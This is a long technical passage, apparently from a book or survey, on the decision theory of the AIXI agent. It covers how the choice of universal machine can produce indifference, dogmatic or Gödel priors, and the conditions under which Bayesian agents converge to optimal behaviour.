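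(Being best on one's own source does not always suffice. Suppose the class contains only "always green" and "always red", and we count errors. A forecaster who always guesses green makes none on the first lamp, but a rival who guesses green until the first red and red afterwards ties there and makes a single error on the second lamp.)

The loss bounds also give a reason to prefer some weights over others. Pareto optimality gives none, because every mixture with positive weights is Pareto optimal. Hutter compares the bounds for all weightings that a short program can approximate from below. Relative to any of these, the weights 2^(−K(ν)) increase ln(1/w(ν)) by at most a constant in every environment. He admits that this is something of a bootstrap argument for Ockham's razor, since the restriction to simple weightings already relies on the razor. The argument does not carry over to action,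 where the general bound on AIXI's shortfall is uninformative for any weight of one half or less.

### Optimal by construction

AIXI can also be defended without such a bound. Hutter suggests that it may simply count as Bayes-optimal by construction, like Laplace's rule for coins of unknown bias and John Gittins's solution to the bandit problem. Gittins considered buttons with unknown and unrelated payoffs. His method is to compute a number for each button from that button's own record and press the button with the highest number, which maximizes expected discounted reward under the prior. The resulting policy may settle on an inferior button for ever, but it still solves Gittins's problem, which did not require always finding the best button.

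On this view, a theorem comparing AIXI with an agent that knows μ measures how much harder acting becomes when μ is unknown, not whether AIXI is optimal. Hutter calls this view the "easy way out", and writes in the same paper that there is still no convincing notion of optimality for AIXI.

He also argues that the agent should not be blamed for failing at tasks that no policy can solve. This is fair for the irreversible choice, where any policy that does well in one environment does badly in the other. The argument helps less with the untried button, where an agent that tries the right button once, and keeps pressing it only if it gives more reward, acts optimally from the second step on in both environments. The Bayes-optimal agent with a weight of 0.05 on the better outcome never acts optimally if the better outcome is the true one.

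Why maximize expected value under a prior at all? Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule from assumptions about betting. An agent is about to see one of finitely many symbols. A bet specifies a payoff for each symbol, possibly negative, and the agent sorts bets into acceptable and rejectable ones. Four axioms define strict rationality:

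1. Every bet is acceptable or rejectable, or both.
2. A bet is acceptable exactly when the opposite bet, with all payoffs reversed in sign, is rejectable.
3. If two bets are acceptable, so is any combination of them in positive amounts.
4. A bet that pays a profit whatever happens is acceptable and not rejectable.

Suppose an agent accepts one bet that pays 1 on green and costs 2 on red, and another that costs 2 on green and pays 1 on red. By the third axiom, it must accept both together, which costs 1 whichever colour appears. By the second axiom, a sure profit of 1 is then rejectable. This violates the fourth axiom, so an agent that obeys the axioms can't accept both bets.

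Sunehag and Hutter prove that any agent that obeys the axioms behaves as if it had a probability for each symbol. It accepts every bet with a positive expected payoff and none with a negative one. Geometrically, a bet is a point in space, and the axioms imply that the acceptable bets fill one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, scaled so that its entries sum to one, gives the probabilities.

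To get from bets to actions, they treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. The possible outcomes are the histories the policy might produce, and each history's payoff is its discounted reward. A strictly rational agent then picks the policy with the highest expected value under some prior belief ξ. They consider these axioms suitable for an agent that can optimize its plan for its entire life, and propose weaker ones for agents that can't. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so the strict version applies to it.

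The theorem proves that a prior exists but does not determine which one, and any assignment of probabilities satisfies the axioms. Two agents facing the untried button at γ = 0.9 might assign weights of 0.05 and 0.2 to the environment where it pays 1. The first stays with the left button, as before. The second values a trial at 0.56 and presses right. Both are strictly rational, and each is Bayes-optimal under its own prior. If the button does pay 1, the first agent gets a value of 0.5 and the second gets 1. If it pays nothing, they get 0.5 and 0.45. Which agent does better depends on μ, which the axioms do not constrain. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that a policy optimal for the designer's chosen prior may have a much lower value in the true environment.

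Bayes optimality would guarantee success on average if some real process drew environments according to the agent's prior, but no known process produces environments with frequencies proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). The weights describe how the agent divides its confidence among environments, and the agent is optimal relative to those weights.

Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent able to destroy itself can satisfy a guarantee about its later errors by doing so, since it then makes no more errors. A strictly rational agent maximizes expected value from the first step, so it takes the lost reward into account and will not destroy itself merely to meet such a guarantee. They therefore want rational choice as well as bounds on errors, but concede that nothing can rule out disaster in fully general environments.

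### AIXI as the upper end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg–Hutter score to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, which is at the end because it maximizes the score by definition. The paper adds that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment, only the highest average under the universal prior, which is a correct description of Bayes optimality. Whether this makes AIXI the most intelligent possible agent depends on whether the score is a good measure of intelligence, and AIXI's maximal score is not evidence that it is.

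The Legg–Hutter scores of deterministic policies need not form a continuum. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on an environment where the first action leads irreversibly to heaven or hell. Under this prior, every deterministic policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

*From AGI to ASI* also makes the stronger claim that a specialised system, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but that AIXI, given the same training data, is guaranteed to come out ahead eventually as the set broadens towards all computable tasks. This follows if the task weights approach AIXI's own prior as the set grows, but broadening the set is not enough by itself. For example, in the two-press box, a test that included both environments but gave the good one a weight of 0.2 would score AIXI's plan at 0.80 and pressing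 left twice at 1. Changing the universal prior can even reverse a ranking by intelligence. The paper acknowledges that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one, but notes that restricting the class strictly to tasks of human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

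## How AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of prior

Every universal machine defines its own universal prior, and with it a different AIXI. For a predictor, changing the machine costs at most a constant. If U and V are universal machines, there are positive constants c and C such that

c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x)

for every string x, where M_U and M_V are Solomonoff's M on the two machines. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists therefore regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for all of them. For AIXI, however, Leike and Hutter show that there can be no such invariance theorem.

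The two-sided inequality still holds when the mixture takes actions as inputs, and it carries over to values. At the start, a policy's value on V lies between c and C times its value on U. These bounds are too loose to show which of two policies is better on V. Suppose c is 0.01 and two policies have values of 0.9 and 0.5 on U. On V, the first policy's value may be only 0.009 while the second's is still 0.5, so AIXI on V prefers the second. For a predictor, by contrast, the same factor of 0.01 adds at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of log loss over its whole future.

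### A hidden coin that swaps the buttons

The first of Leike and Hutter's bad priors, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, whose discount weights are zero after some step m. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. The prior is defined using a machine U′, built from an ordinary universal machine U, that treats the first m bits of every program as a key. If the k-th bit of the key is 0, U′ passes the agent's k-th action on to the rest of the program. If the bit is 1, it passes on the other action instead. After step m, it passes on every action unchanged. U′ is universal because a key of m zeros followed by any program for U makes U′ behave exactly as U would.

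All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight. For the agent, this is equivalent to a hidden fair coin deciding at every step whether to swap the two buttons. Whichever button it presses, the program receives "left" or "right" with probability 1/2 each. The percepts up to step m, including the rewards, therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Every policy is Bayes-optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

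Experience doesn't help the agent within its lifetime. Suppose the right button has given a reward of 1 nine times in a row, and consider a program in which left gives 0.5 and right gives 1. The agent can infer from the history that the first nine bits of the key were zeros, but the tenth is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under this program, both buttons have an expected reward of 0.75 on the next press. The construction also works with more than two actions if the key shifts them cyclically.

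The indifference prior is nearly as bad for a predictor. Running U on U′ takes m extra bits, so the bound on the number of errors rises by m, which is as many errors as a predictor can make in a lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter note this parallel, and also that the result disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. The indifference prior therefore shows that a constant can be too large for a short lifetime, which was already a problem for prediction.

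### Reward zero after any deviation

The dogmatic prior does much more damage at a much lower cost in bits. Choose any computable deterministic policy π, for example "always press left". For each environment ν in the class, define a modified environment ρ_ν that works as follows:

1. As long as every action is the one π would take, ρ_ν gives the same percepts as ν, with the same probabilities.
2. From the first other action onwards, ρ_ν gives a reward of 0 at every step for ever.

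Since π is computable, a program can check each action against it, so ρ_ν also belongs to the class. Let ρ be the average of all the ρ_ν, using the original weights w(ν), and mix it with ξ:

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε of its original weight, so ξ′ is another universal mixture. (This is the form in Leike's thesis. The 2015 paper uses slightly different weights and a single punishing environment that imitates ξ.)

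By the theorem, for any history h that π could have produced, if V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε, then the action π takes after h is the only optimal action in ξ′.

To prove this, suppose the agent has acted as π would so far. Each ρ_ν then gives h the same probability as ν does, so ρ(h) = ξ(h). It follows that ξ′(h) = εξ(h) + (1 − ε)ξ(h) = ξ(h). The posterior weight of the ρ part is (1 − ε)ρ(h)/ξ′(h), which is 1 − ε, exactly what it was at the start. Value is linear in the weights, so for any next action a and any policy σ for the steps after it,

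V(σ, ξ′, ha) = ε V(σ, ξ, ha) + (1 − ε) V(σ, ρ, ha).

If the agent takes π's action and keeps following π, then ξ and ρ assign the same probabilities to everything that happens next, so the value is V(π, ξ, h), which is greater than ε by assumption. If the agent takes any other action, ρ gives no further reward, so the second term is zero. The first term is at most ε because no value exceeds 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε, which is less than the value of following π.

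The same argument applies after each later percept, so AIXI keeps following π as long as π's expected value under ξ exceeds ε.

### The effect of an ε of 0.01

Suppose a box's left button always gives a reward of 0.5 and its right button always gives 1. Let π be the policy "always press left" and let ε be 0.01.

ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. It dominates ξ with a constant of 0.01, so its total log loss is at most 6.64 bits higher than ξ's for any sequence of actions and percepts. If a deterministic environment has weight 2^(−20) in ξ, the bound on the number of wrong guesses about its percepts rises from 20 under ξ to 26 under ξ′.

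The agent, however, presses left and loses 0.5 in reward at every step. Once ξ accurately predicts the left button's reward, following π is worth about 0.5, while pressing right is worth at most 0.01. That limit holds even if ξ assigns probability 1 to the right button giving a reward of 1 forever, because ξ now has only a hundredth of the weight.

(Before ξ has learned what left pays, V(π, ξ, h) might conceivably drop below 0.01. A smaller ε removes the doubt. Because the box is deterministic, V(π, ξ, h) is always at least half of the box's prior weight, by the same argument as in Orseau's proof. If this weight is 2^(−20), an ε of 2^(−22) keeps the agent on the left button from the first step, and costs the predictor at most 22 bits.)

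Patience would have helped with the untried button, where a failed experiment lost the agent one step. It doesn't help here, because the agent expects the punishment to last forever. Pressing right is therefore worth at most 0.01, whatever the discount weights.

The agent never finds out that the threat is empty because, while it presses left, the true environment μ and its punishing copy ρ_μ assign the same probability to every percept. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 or more in favour of the copy, however many times the agent presses. Its forecasts for the left button are accurate throughout, and on-policy convergence holds.

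A single press of the right button would be enough to test every ρ_ν, because they all predict a reward of 0. A reward of 1 would refute them all and leave the agent with the ordinary mixture ξ. It would also add 6.64 bits to the agent's log loss, which is the entire difference between ξ′ and ξ as predictors. On the history the agent actually produces, ξ′ and ξ make identical forecasts, so this difference never appears.

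If the left button gave no reward, the agent would learn this, the expected value of π would fall below 0.01, and the agent would eventually have so little to lose that it would try the right button. But a smaller ε can postpone this for as long as we like. After any finite history, some environment in the class still gives a reward for continuing with π, so V(π, ξ, h) is always above zero. There are only finitely many histories of a given length, so we can choose an ε below the value of π after every one of them. AIXI then follows π for, say, the first thousand steps, and discounting makes later rewards negligible.

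Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI has almost the same value as that policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, this holds for any deterministic policy, since a finite table can store its actions. Each such policy is then the only Bayes-optimal one, at every history it can produce, under a prior made for it.

### Scores on another machine's measure

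Since a policy's Legg–Hutter score is its value in ξ, the scores depend on the machine too. AIXI can score close to the minimum if its prior differs from the measure's. The agent with the lowest score, which Leike and Hutter call "AIXI's twin sister", minimizes expected reward in ξ. Some computable policies score arbitrarily close to this minimum, and others arbitrarily close to the score of an AIXI that shares the measure's prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for one of the low-scoring policies does nearly as badly.

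Changing the measure's prior can also make the same agent score badly. One such prior gives 1 per cent of its weight to ξ and 99 per cent to the environment that punishes an agent for ever if it starts with the action AIXI on machine U would choose, and rewards it if it starts with any other. This prior is universal, but AIXI on U scores at most 0.01 by the resulting measure, while every deterministic policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

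Any computable policy π, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum under some choice of prior. A dogmatic prior ξ′ achieves this by lowering the scores of policies that depart from π. The histories that π produces have the same probabilities in ξ′ as in the original measure ξ, so π's own score stays the same. With ε = 0.01, a deterministic policy that departs from π on the first step scores at most 0.01 under ξ′, however well it scored under ξ. If π scored 0.5 under ξ, it still scores 0.5 under ξ′, where that may be close to the maximum.

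Balanced Pareto optimality, which is the same property as a maximal score, depends on the machine in the same way.

### Bandits and sequence prediction

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can fail even at simple tasks, depending on which machine defines its prior. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any button with a nonzero expected reward in a bandit problem, or going round any loop that yields some reward in a Markov decision process. Leike adds that this can happen even in ergodic processes, where the agent can always recover from a mistake, if its effective horizon is bounded. A permanent hell is impossible in such processes, but expecting a long enough stretch without reward deters the agent just as well. At γ = 0.9, the value remaining after 44 steps without reward is at most 0.01.

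A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI fail at sequence prediction, where the agent guesses the next bit of a computable sequence and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get about half. AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards still converge to the truth, so on the bits that π gets wrong, it comes to predict almost with certainty that its own guess will be wrong. It makes that guess anyway because it assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to the hypothesis that the right answer would end all future reward.

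AIXI does succeed at this task if it looks only one step ahead. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. The theorem requires the value of following π to stay above ε. With a long horizon, this value stays near 1/3, far above ε. With a horizon of one step, it is the probability that π's next guess is right. Suppose ξ puts this at 0.001 and gives the opposite guess a probability of 0.999. Following π is then worth 0.001, while deviating is worth 0.01 × 0.999, almost ten times as much. The agent therefore deviates and receives a reward of 1, which rules out every punishing environment. In a bandit problem, a short horizon would not help, because the value of pressing a button that reliably gives a reward of 0.5 stays above ε at every step.

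Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents in general, not only those with a class of environments as large as AIXI's, are vulnerable to dogmatic priors if one can reweight the environments freely. The main exception they give is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with an effective horizon that grows without limit.

### A machine that blocks every proof

The choice of machine can affect how a computable approximation to AIXI behaves, even when it leaves the prior unchanged. One such approximation, Hutter's AIXItl, considers programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs a proposed action and a claimed lower bound on the value of its own policy. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof, no longer than some fixed length, that the program's claimed bound never exceeds the policy's true value. It then takes the action proposed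 by the accepted program with the highest bound.

Leike defines a machine U′ that works like U except that, at step k, it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output 2, an impossible value because values never exceed 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so U′ and U always give the same output. But Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. Proving any program trustworthy would also prove that consistency, so AIXItl finds no program to trust and never acts, whatever limits we set on time, program length and proof length. Leike calls this the Gödel prior, although the problem comes from how one describes the machine to the proof system.

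### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would choose any of these machines on purpose. Leike and Hutter agree that the ones behind the indifference and dogmatic priors should be considered unnatural, and they hope such examples will help define what a natural machine is. Their view has some merit. An ordinary prior contains environments that punish an agent for leaving the left button, but it also contains environments that reward it for leaving, with programs of about the same length, whereas the dogmatic prior favours the punishing ones.

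Leike and Hutter mention a 2013 proposal by Shane Legg and Joel Veness for a "symmetric" prior, under which a policy that acts at random scores 1/2. One way to get this is to give every environment the same weight as a copy in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. But a single percept can destroy this balance. For example, suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at the first step whatever the agent does, then 0.8 for each press of left, and 0 forever from the first press of right. Its inverted copy starts with a reward of 0. Suppose each has a weight of 0.49, and the rest is spread over a symmetric universal prior. If the first reward is 1, the agent can discard the copy, and the punishing environment then has a weight of at least 0.96. The agent will keep pressing left if left gives 0.8, even in a world where right would give 1.

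Another possible restriction is on compiler length, the number of extra bits one machine needs to imitate another. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their two constructions, where U is the ordinary machine and U′ the bad one:

| Prior | Bits to run U′ on U | Bits to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

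A 1,000-bit limit on the compilers between a reference machine U and another machine U′ would exclude the indifference prior for a lifetime of a million steps, because its construction uses a million-bit compiler to run U on U′. Such a limit does little against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, running U on U′ takes only 7 bits, and a policy as simple as "always press left" adds very little to the program that runs U′ on U. With ε = 1/2, a single bit is enough to make AIXI keep to any computable policy whose expected value under ξ is more than 0.5. A limit strict enough to exclude these machines would also exclude almost any machine that differs from U in a practical way. Leike and Hutter also point out that the limit presupposes a reference machine, so it only moves the arbitrary choice to that machine.

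In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to remove the dependence on a reference machine. He begins with a string s of a million random bits, which has probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. A second machine prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and passes the rest of the program to the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2. It can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

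He turned this into a random walk over universal machines. After reading one random bit, a universal machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would. If that other machine is also universal, the walk moves to it. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights, and the weighted average over machines would give each string a probability that didn't depend on any single machine.

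The random walk among all universal machines has no stationary distribution. Müller constructs an infinite series of these machines in which the i-th becomes the next after i random bits with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the series at its first machine has at least that chance of moving along it forever.

Müller's second argument is more general. Relabelling the outputs of every machine by a fixed computable rule, such as swapping all the zeros and ones, leaves the random walk unchanged. A string and its relabelled version would therefore need equal probabilities. But different rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't have a finite sum unless they are all zero. Müller compares this to describing the state of a gas in bits, where someone has to make an arbitrary choice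 about whether to list the positions or the velocities of the particles first. He thinks that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of the same ambiguity. His theorems don't prove this, since they concern his own random walk, but nobody has a method that avoids the problem.

Stable shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, a certain code word anywhere in the program resets the machine to a fixed universal machine. But someone has to choose the code word and the fixed machine, and relabelling the outputs turns any such set into another that is just as good.

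Even a natural machine would not make AIXI optimal in every environment, because Orseau's theorem about agents that stop exploring applies to every universal prior, whatever machine it comes from. A natural machine could at most rule out the extreme cases.

### AIXI as a relative theory

Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. They write that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only as a "relative theory", in which a policy can be called intelligent only with respect to a particular machine. They attribute this to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting reward before it has explored enough to correct its prior.

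Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still uses the dogmatic prior to explain why AIXI may never learn to act optimally. It mentions adding exploration to the agent as a remedy, which changes the decision rule but does not settle which prior to use.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes choosing the reference machine by convention, as a "Schelling point" (an option people converge on because they expect others to do the same). People could still write programs in any language by adding an interpreter. If the machine is well chosen, the constants in the paper's theorems stay small, and the exact choice otherwise matters little. These theorems are about prediction, where a small constant is harmless. For AIXI, a convention would settle which agent the name refers to, but a machine 7 bits away from the agreed one could still produce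 an agent that always presses the left button.

The alternative is to assert only what holds for every universal machine, as described in *Realism about the external world*. On-policy convergence holds for all of them, since its proof needs only a positive weight for the true environment. But which button AIXI will press in the two-button box depends on the choice of machine, because one universal prior keeps it on the left button and another keeps it on the right.

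## When a Bayesian agent converges to optimal behaviour

A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI pressing one button by giving high weight to environments where any other action is punished forever. In some classes of environments, an agent can always recover from its mistakes, so no punishment has to be permanent. Hutter's 2002 self-optimizing theorem implies that a Bayes-optimal agent for one of these classes can learn to act optimally, provided it looks far enough ahead. Roughly, if a single policy comes close to the best attainable value in every environment of the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

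### A rival that does well everywhere

Take agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps that weight all rewards equally, and let V(π, ν) be the expected reward per step of policy π in environment ν. Suppose a policy σ falls only a little short of the best value in each environment. Its weighted average shortfall is

Δ = Σ w(ν) [V\*(ν) − V(σ, ν)].

If π is Bayes-optimal and μ is the true environment, then

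w(μ) [V\*(μ) − V(π, μ)] ≤ Σ w(ν) [V\*(ν) − V(π, ν)] ≤ Δ.

The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, so adding the terms for the other environments cannot lower the total. The second holds because π has the highest weighted average value, and therefore the lowest weighted average shortfall. Dividing by w(μ) gives

V\*(μ) − V(π, μ) ≤ Δ/w(μ).

The general bound on a Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall, (1 − w(μ))/w(μ), came from comparing the agent with a policy that is optimal in μ but may do badly in every other environment. Here the comparison policy does well in every environment, so Δ can be small.

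Suppose there is a policy for each lifetime m, and the shortfalls of these policies go to zero in every environment as m grows. Then Δ goes to zero as well. This holds even in an infinite class, where some shortfalls may shrink very slowly, because finitely many environments hold all but a thousandth of the weight and the rest can never add more than 0.001 to Δ. Since w(μ) does not depend on m, the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall also goes to zero. Policies whose shortfalls go to zero in every environment are called self-optimizing.

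Suppose again that the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to the environment where the untried button gives 1. A policy that tries the button once, and then keeps to the better button, loses nothing in that environment and loses 0.5 once in the other. Δ is therefore 0.95 × 0.5/m = 0.475/m per step. If the untried button does give 1, the Bayes-optimal agent falls short by at most 0.475/(0.05m) = 9.5/m per step, which is less than 0.01 for a lifetime of 1,000 steps. The bound is exact at m = 19, where the agent is indifferent between trying the button and never trying it, and never trying it loses 0.5 = 9.5/19 per step. For lifetimes of 20 steps or more, the agent tries the button immediately.

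This bound depends on the weight through 1/w(μ), whereas a predictor's loss bound depends on it only through ln(1/w(μ)). At a weight of 2^(−20), the Bayes-optimal agent's guarantee is about a million times weaker than the rival's. The agent still converges, because Δ goes to zero while the factor stays fixed, but it may take a very long time. If the rival's shortfall shrinks like m^(−1/3), offsetting a factor of 2^20 requires a lifetime 2^60 (about 10^18) times as long.

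### Which histories the theorem covers

The finite-lifetime version compares a different agent for each m. An agent that discounts its rewards lives forever, and its shortfall at step t concerns only the rewards from t onwards. The same derivation works after a history h, with posterior weights in place of prior ones:

V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) ≤ (1/w(μ | h)) · Σ w(ν | h) [V\*(ν, h) − V(σₜ, ν, h)].

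Here σₜ is a rival that takes over from the agent at step t. There can be a different rival for each step.

The factor 1/w(μ | h) now changes with the history, and the bound would be useless if this factor grew without limit. The factor equals w(μ)^(−1) times the ratio of the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to the percepts. As in the theorem on merging of opinions, this ratio converges to a finite limit with probability 1 when μ produces the percepts. The posterior weight of the true environment therefore stays above some positive number.

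The theorem has these conditions:

1. The class is countable, contains μ, and gives every environment a positive prior weight.
2. Rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum.
3. There is a single sequence of rivals σ₁, σ₂, … such that, for every environment ν in the class, the shortfall of σₜ in ν goes to zero with probability 1 along the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent itself produces in μ.

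The last condition is easy to misread. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because the statement in Hutter's 2005 book does not make clear how the histories arise. A guarantee for a learning policy typically covers the histories that policy produces, so it implies only that a Bayes-optimal agent would act well if it took over after that policy had explored.

The untried button example shows the difference. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, the policy that tries the right button once is optimal from its second step on, in both environments. But the Bayes-optimal agent presses left forever, so the right button is still untried at step 1,000,000, and a rival that takes over then would still have to test it. If the button is a dud, testing it loses 0.05 in value, exactly as it would have at step 1. If the button is good, a rival that never tests it falls short by 0.5,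 and one that delays the test keeps pressing the worse button in the meantime. So no sequence of rivals satisfies the third condition.

If the reward at step k has weight 1/k² instead, one wasted step matters less and less over time. The third condition then holds, and this agent eventually tries the button.

### Ergodic Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the last observation serves as the state. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. An agent can then get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. A box whose lamp turns green after a press of right and red after a press of left is ergodic. A box that can jam for good is not. Bandit problems are ergodic in a trivial way, because they have only one state. (Many authors ask for more, for instance that every policy visits all the states.)

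Hutter shows that a crude policy does well in every ergodic process with finitely many states. The policy acts at random for the first m^(2/3) of its m steps, counting how often each action leads from one state to another. It then acts as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. With a lifetime of a million steps, the random phase lasts 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent. Frequencies from n trials are typically off by about 1/√n, so the errors are also roughly 1 per cent. The per-step losses from random action and from estimation error both shrink like m^(−1/3).

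The constant in front of m^(−1/3) depends on the environment and may be huge. Suppose a process has ten states and two actions, and every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2. Hutter's argument then guarantees only a (1/4)^9 chance, about 1 in 262,000, that nine random actions lead to a given state.

For a discounting agent, the rival σₜ ignores everything that happened before step t and runs the experiment from scratch. This is wasteful, but it makes the rival's performance independent of the history, so the third condition can hold on the agent's own history, whatever that history is. The experiment must get longer as t grows, to make the estimates more accurate, while its share of the remaining discount weight goes to zero.

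For this reason, the effective horizon has to grow without limit. Hutter's exact requirement is that γₖ₊₁/γₖ tends to 1. With weights of 1/k², an experiment of 10,000 steps that starts at step 1,000,000 takes up about 1 per cent of the remaining weight. Geometric weights do not meet this requirement. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps of an experiment take up about 65 per cent of the remaining weight, no matter when it starts.

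With a growing horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy for any countable class of finite ergodic Markov decision processes converges to optimal value in each of them. The class may contain, for example, all such processes with rational probabilities. Hutter believed the result was new even for bandits.

The theorem's condition applies to the whole class of environments, so an ergodic true environment isn't enough. An agent whose prior covers only bandits, and whose horizon grows, will find the best button. AIXI may never find it on the same bandit, because its prior also covers environments that look like bandits until the agent presses a certain button, after which the agent gets low reward forever.

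### Environments that forgive

The self-optimizing theorem applies only if some policy succeeds in every environment in the class, and it does not identify which classes have such a policy. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for such classes beyond Markov decision processes. They measure success by the undiscounted average reward over a single endless run.

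An environment is recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still attainable after any finite series of actions. In a countable class of recoverable environments, some policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average again and again, but its average may drop in between, so recoverability alone does not guarantee convergence.

For convergence, recovery from mistakes must also be fast. Suppose Ann acts badly for k steps and then learns what the environment is, while Bea has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if Ann can from then on collect as much reward as Bea, minus a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. The full definition also requires the probability of a larger loss to shrink quickly, at a rate that doesn't depend on the history. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, there is a policy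 that attains the best average reward in all of them.

Finite ergodic Markov decision processes are value-stable, and so are prediction tasks, where a bad guess has no effect on the next one. An environment with infinitely many states can also be value-stable. One example is a tower with infinitely many floors and a slot machine on each, where only the ground-floor machine pays, the agent climbs one floor at a time, and a down button takes it straight to the ground floor. The agent can then undo a long climb in one step. If the button instead took the agent down one floor at a time, undoing k steps up would take k steps down, so the tower would be recoverable but not value-stable.

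A loss proportional to k can be enough to make learning impossible. Suppose button A always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, button B never gives any reward. For every number s, there is also an environment where B gives a reward of 2 once the agent has pressed A at least s times and then pressed B more times in a row than it has pressed A in total. An agent that doesn't know s has to keep making these runs of B, and after each one, more than half of all its presses have been B. If B never gives any reward, the agent's average reward therefore falls below 1/2 infinitely often, though always pressing A would have given an average of 1.

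Value-stability is not a necessary condition, however. If we remove the environment where B never yields reward, the remaining environments are still not value-stable, yet a single policy succeeds in all of them.

### A choice that stays open

Hutter remarked in the 2002 paper that not every class admits self-optimizing policies. The irreversible choice between two buttons is an example for agents with a fixed lifetime, since any policy loses at least half of the possible value in one of the two environments. The discounted theorem does not capture this loss, because every policy has the same value after the first step.

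A choice that the agent can put off forever prevents convergence to optimal behaviour. In the one-way button example, two environments both give a reward of 0.5 for pressing left until the agent first presses right. From that press on, one environment gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. As long as the agent presses only left, its history fits both environments.

Suppose a rival takes over at step t, and let D be the expected share of the discount weight left when it first presses right. D is 1 if it presses right immediately and 0 if it never does. The rival falls short by D/2 in the bad environment and by (1 − D)/2 in the good one. These shortfalls add to 1/2, so one is at least 1/4, however far ahead the agent looks. An agent that keeps pressing left therefore never satisfies the third condition, and AIXI's class contains both environments.

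### Strong, weak and in mean

A theorem that does not apply leaves open whether the agent fails. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give two definitions of success in the long run, and Leike adds a third. Each concerns the shortfall V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) along the histories that π produces in μ, and requires convergence for every μ in the class:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the shortfall goes to zero.
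- Weak asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the average of the shortfalls over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected shortfall at step t goes to zero as t grows.

Suppose one button gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and γ = 0.9. An agent that presses the good button except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a shortfall of at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it is not strongly optimal. But its shortfall averages about 0.007 over the first thousand steps, and this average goes to zero as the number of steps grows, so the agent is weakly optimal.

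Suppose that at each step t an agent has a 1/t chance of starting a spell of two bad presses. With probability 1, such spells recur forever, and the shortfall is at least 0.1 in the middle of each, so the agent is not strongly optimal. It is still optimal in mean, because the chance of being in a spell at step t goes to zero.

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other in general. When the policy and environment are both deterministic, there is nothing to average over, so optimality in mean is the same as strong optimality.

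### Changing what the agent no longer checks

Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and his result covers Bayesian agents with any fixed prior. The corridor proof is Leike's version of a theorem from Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

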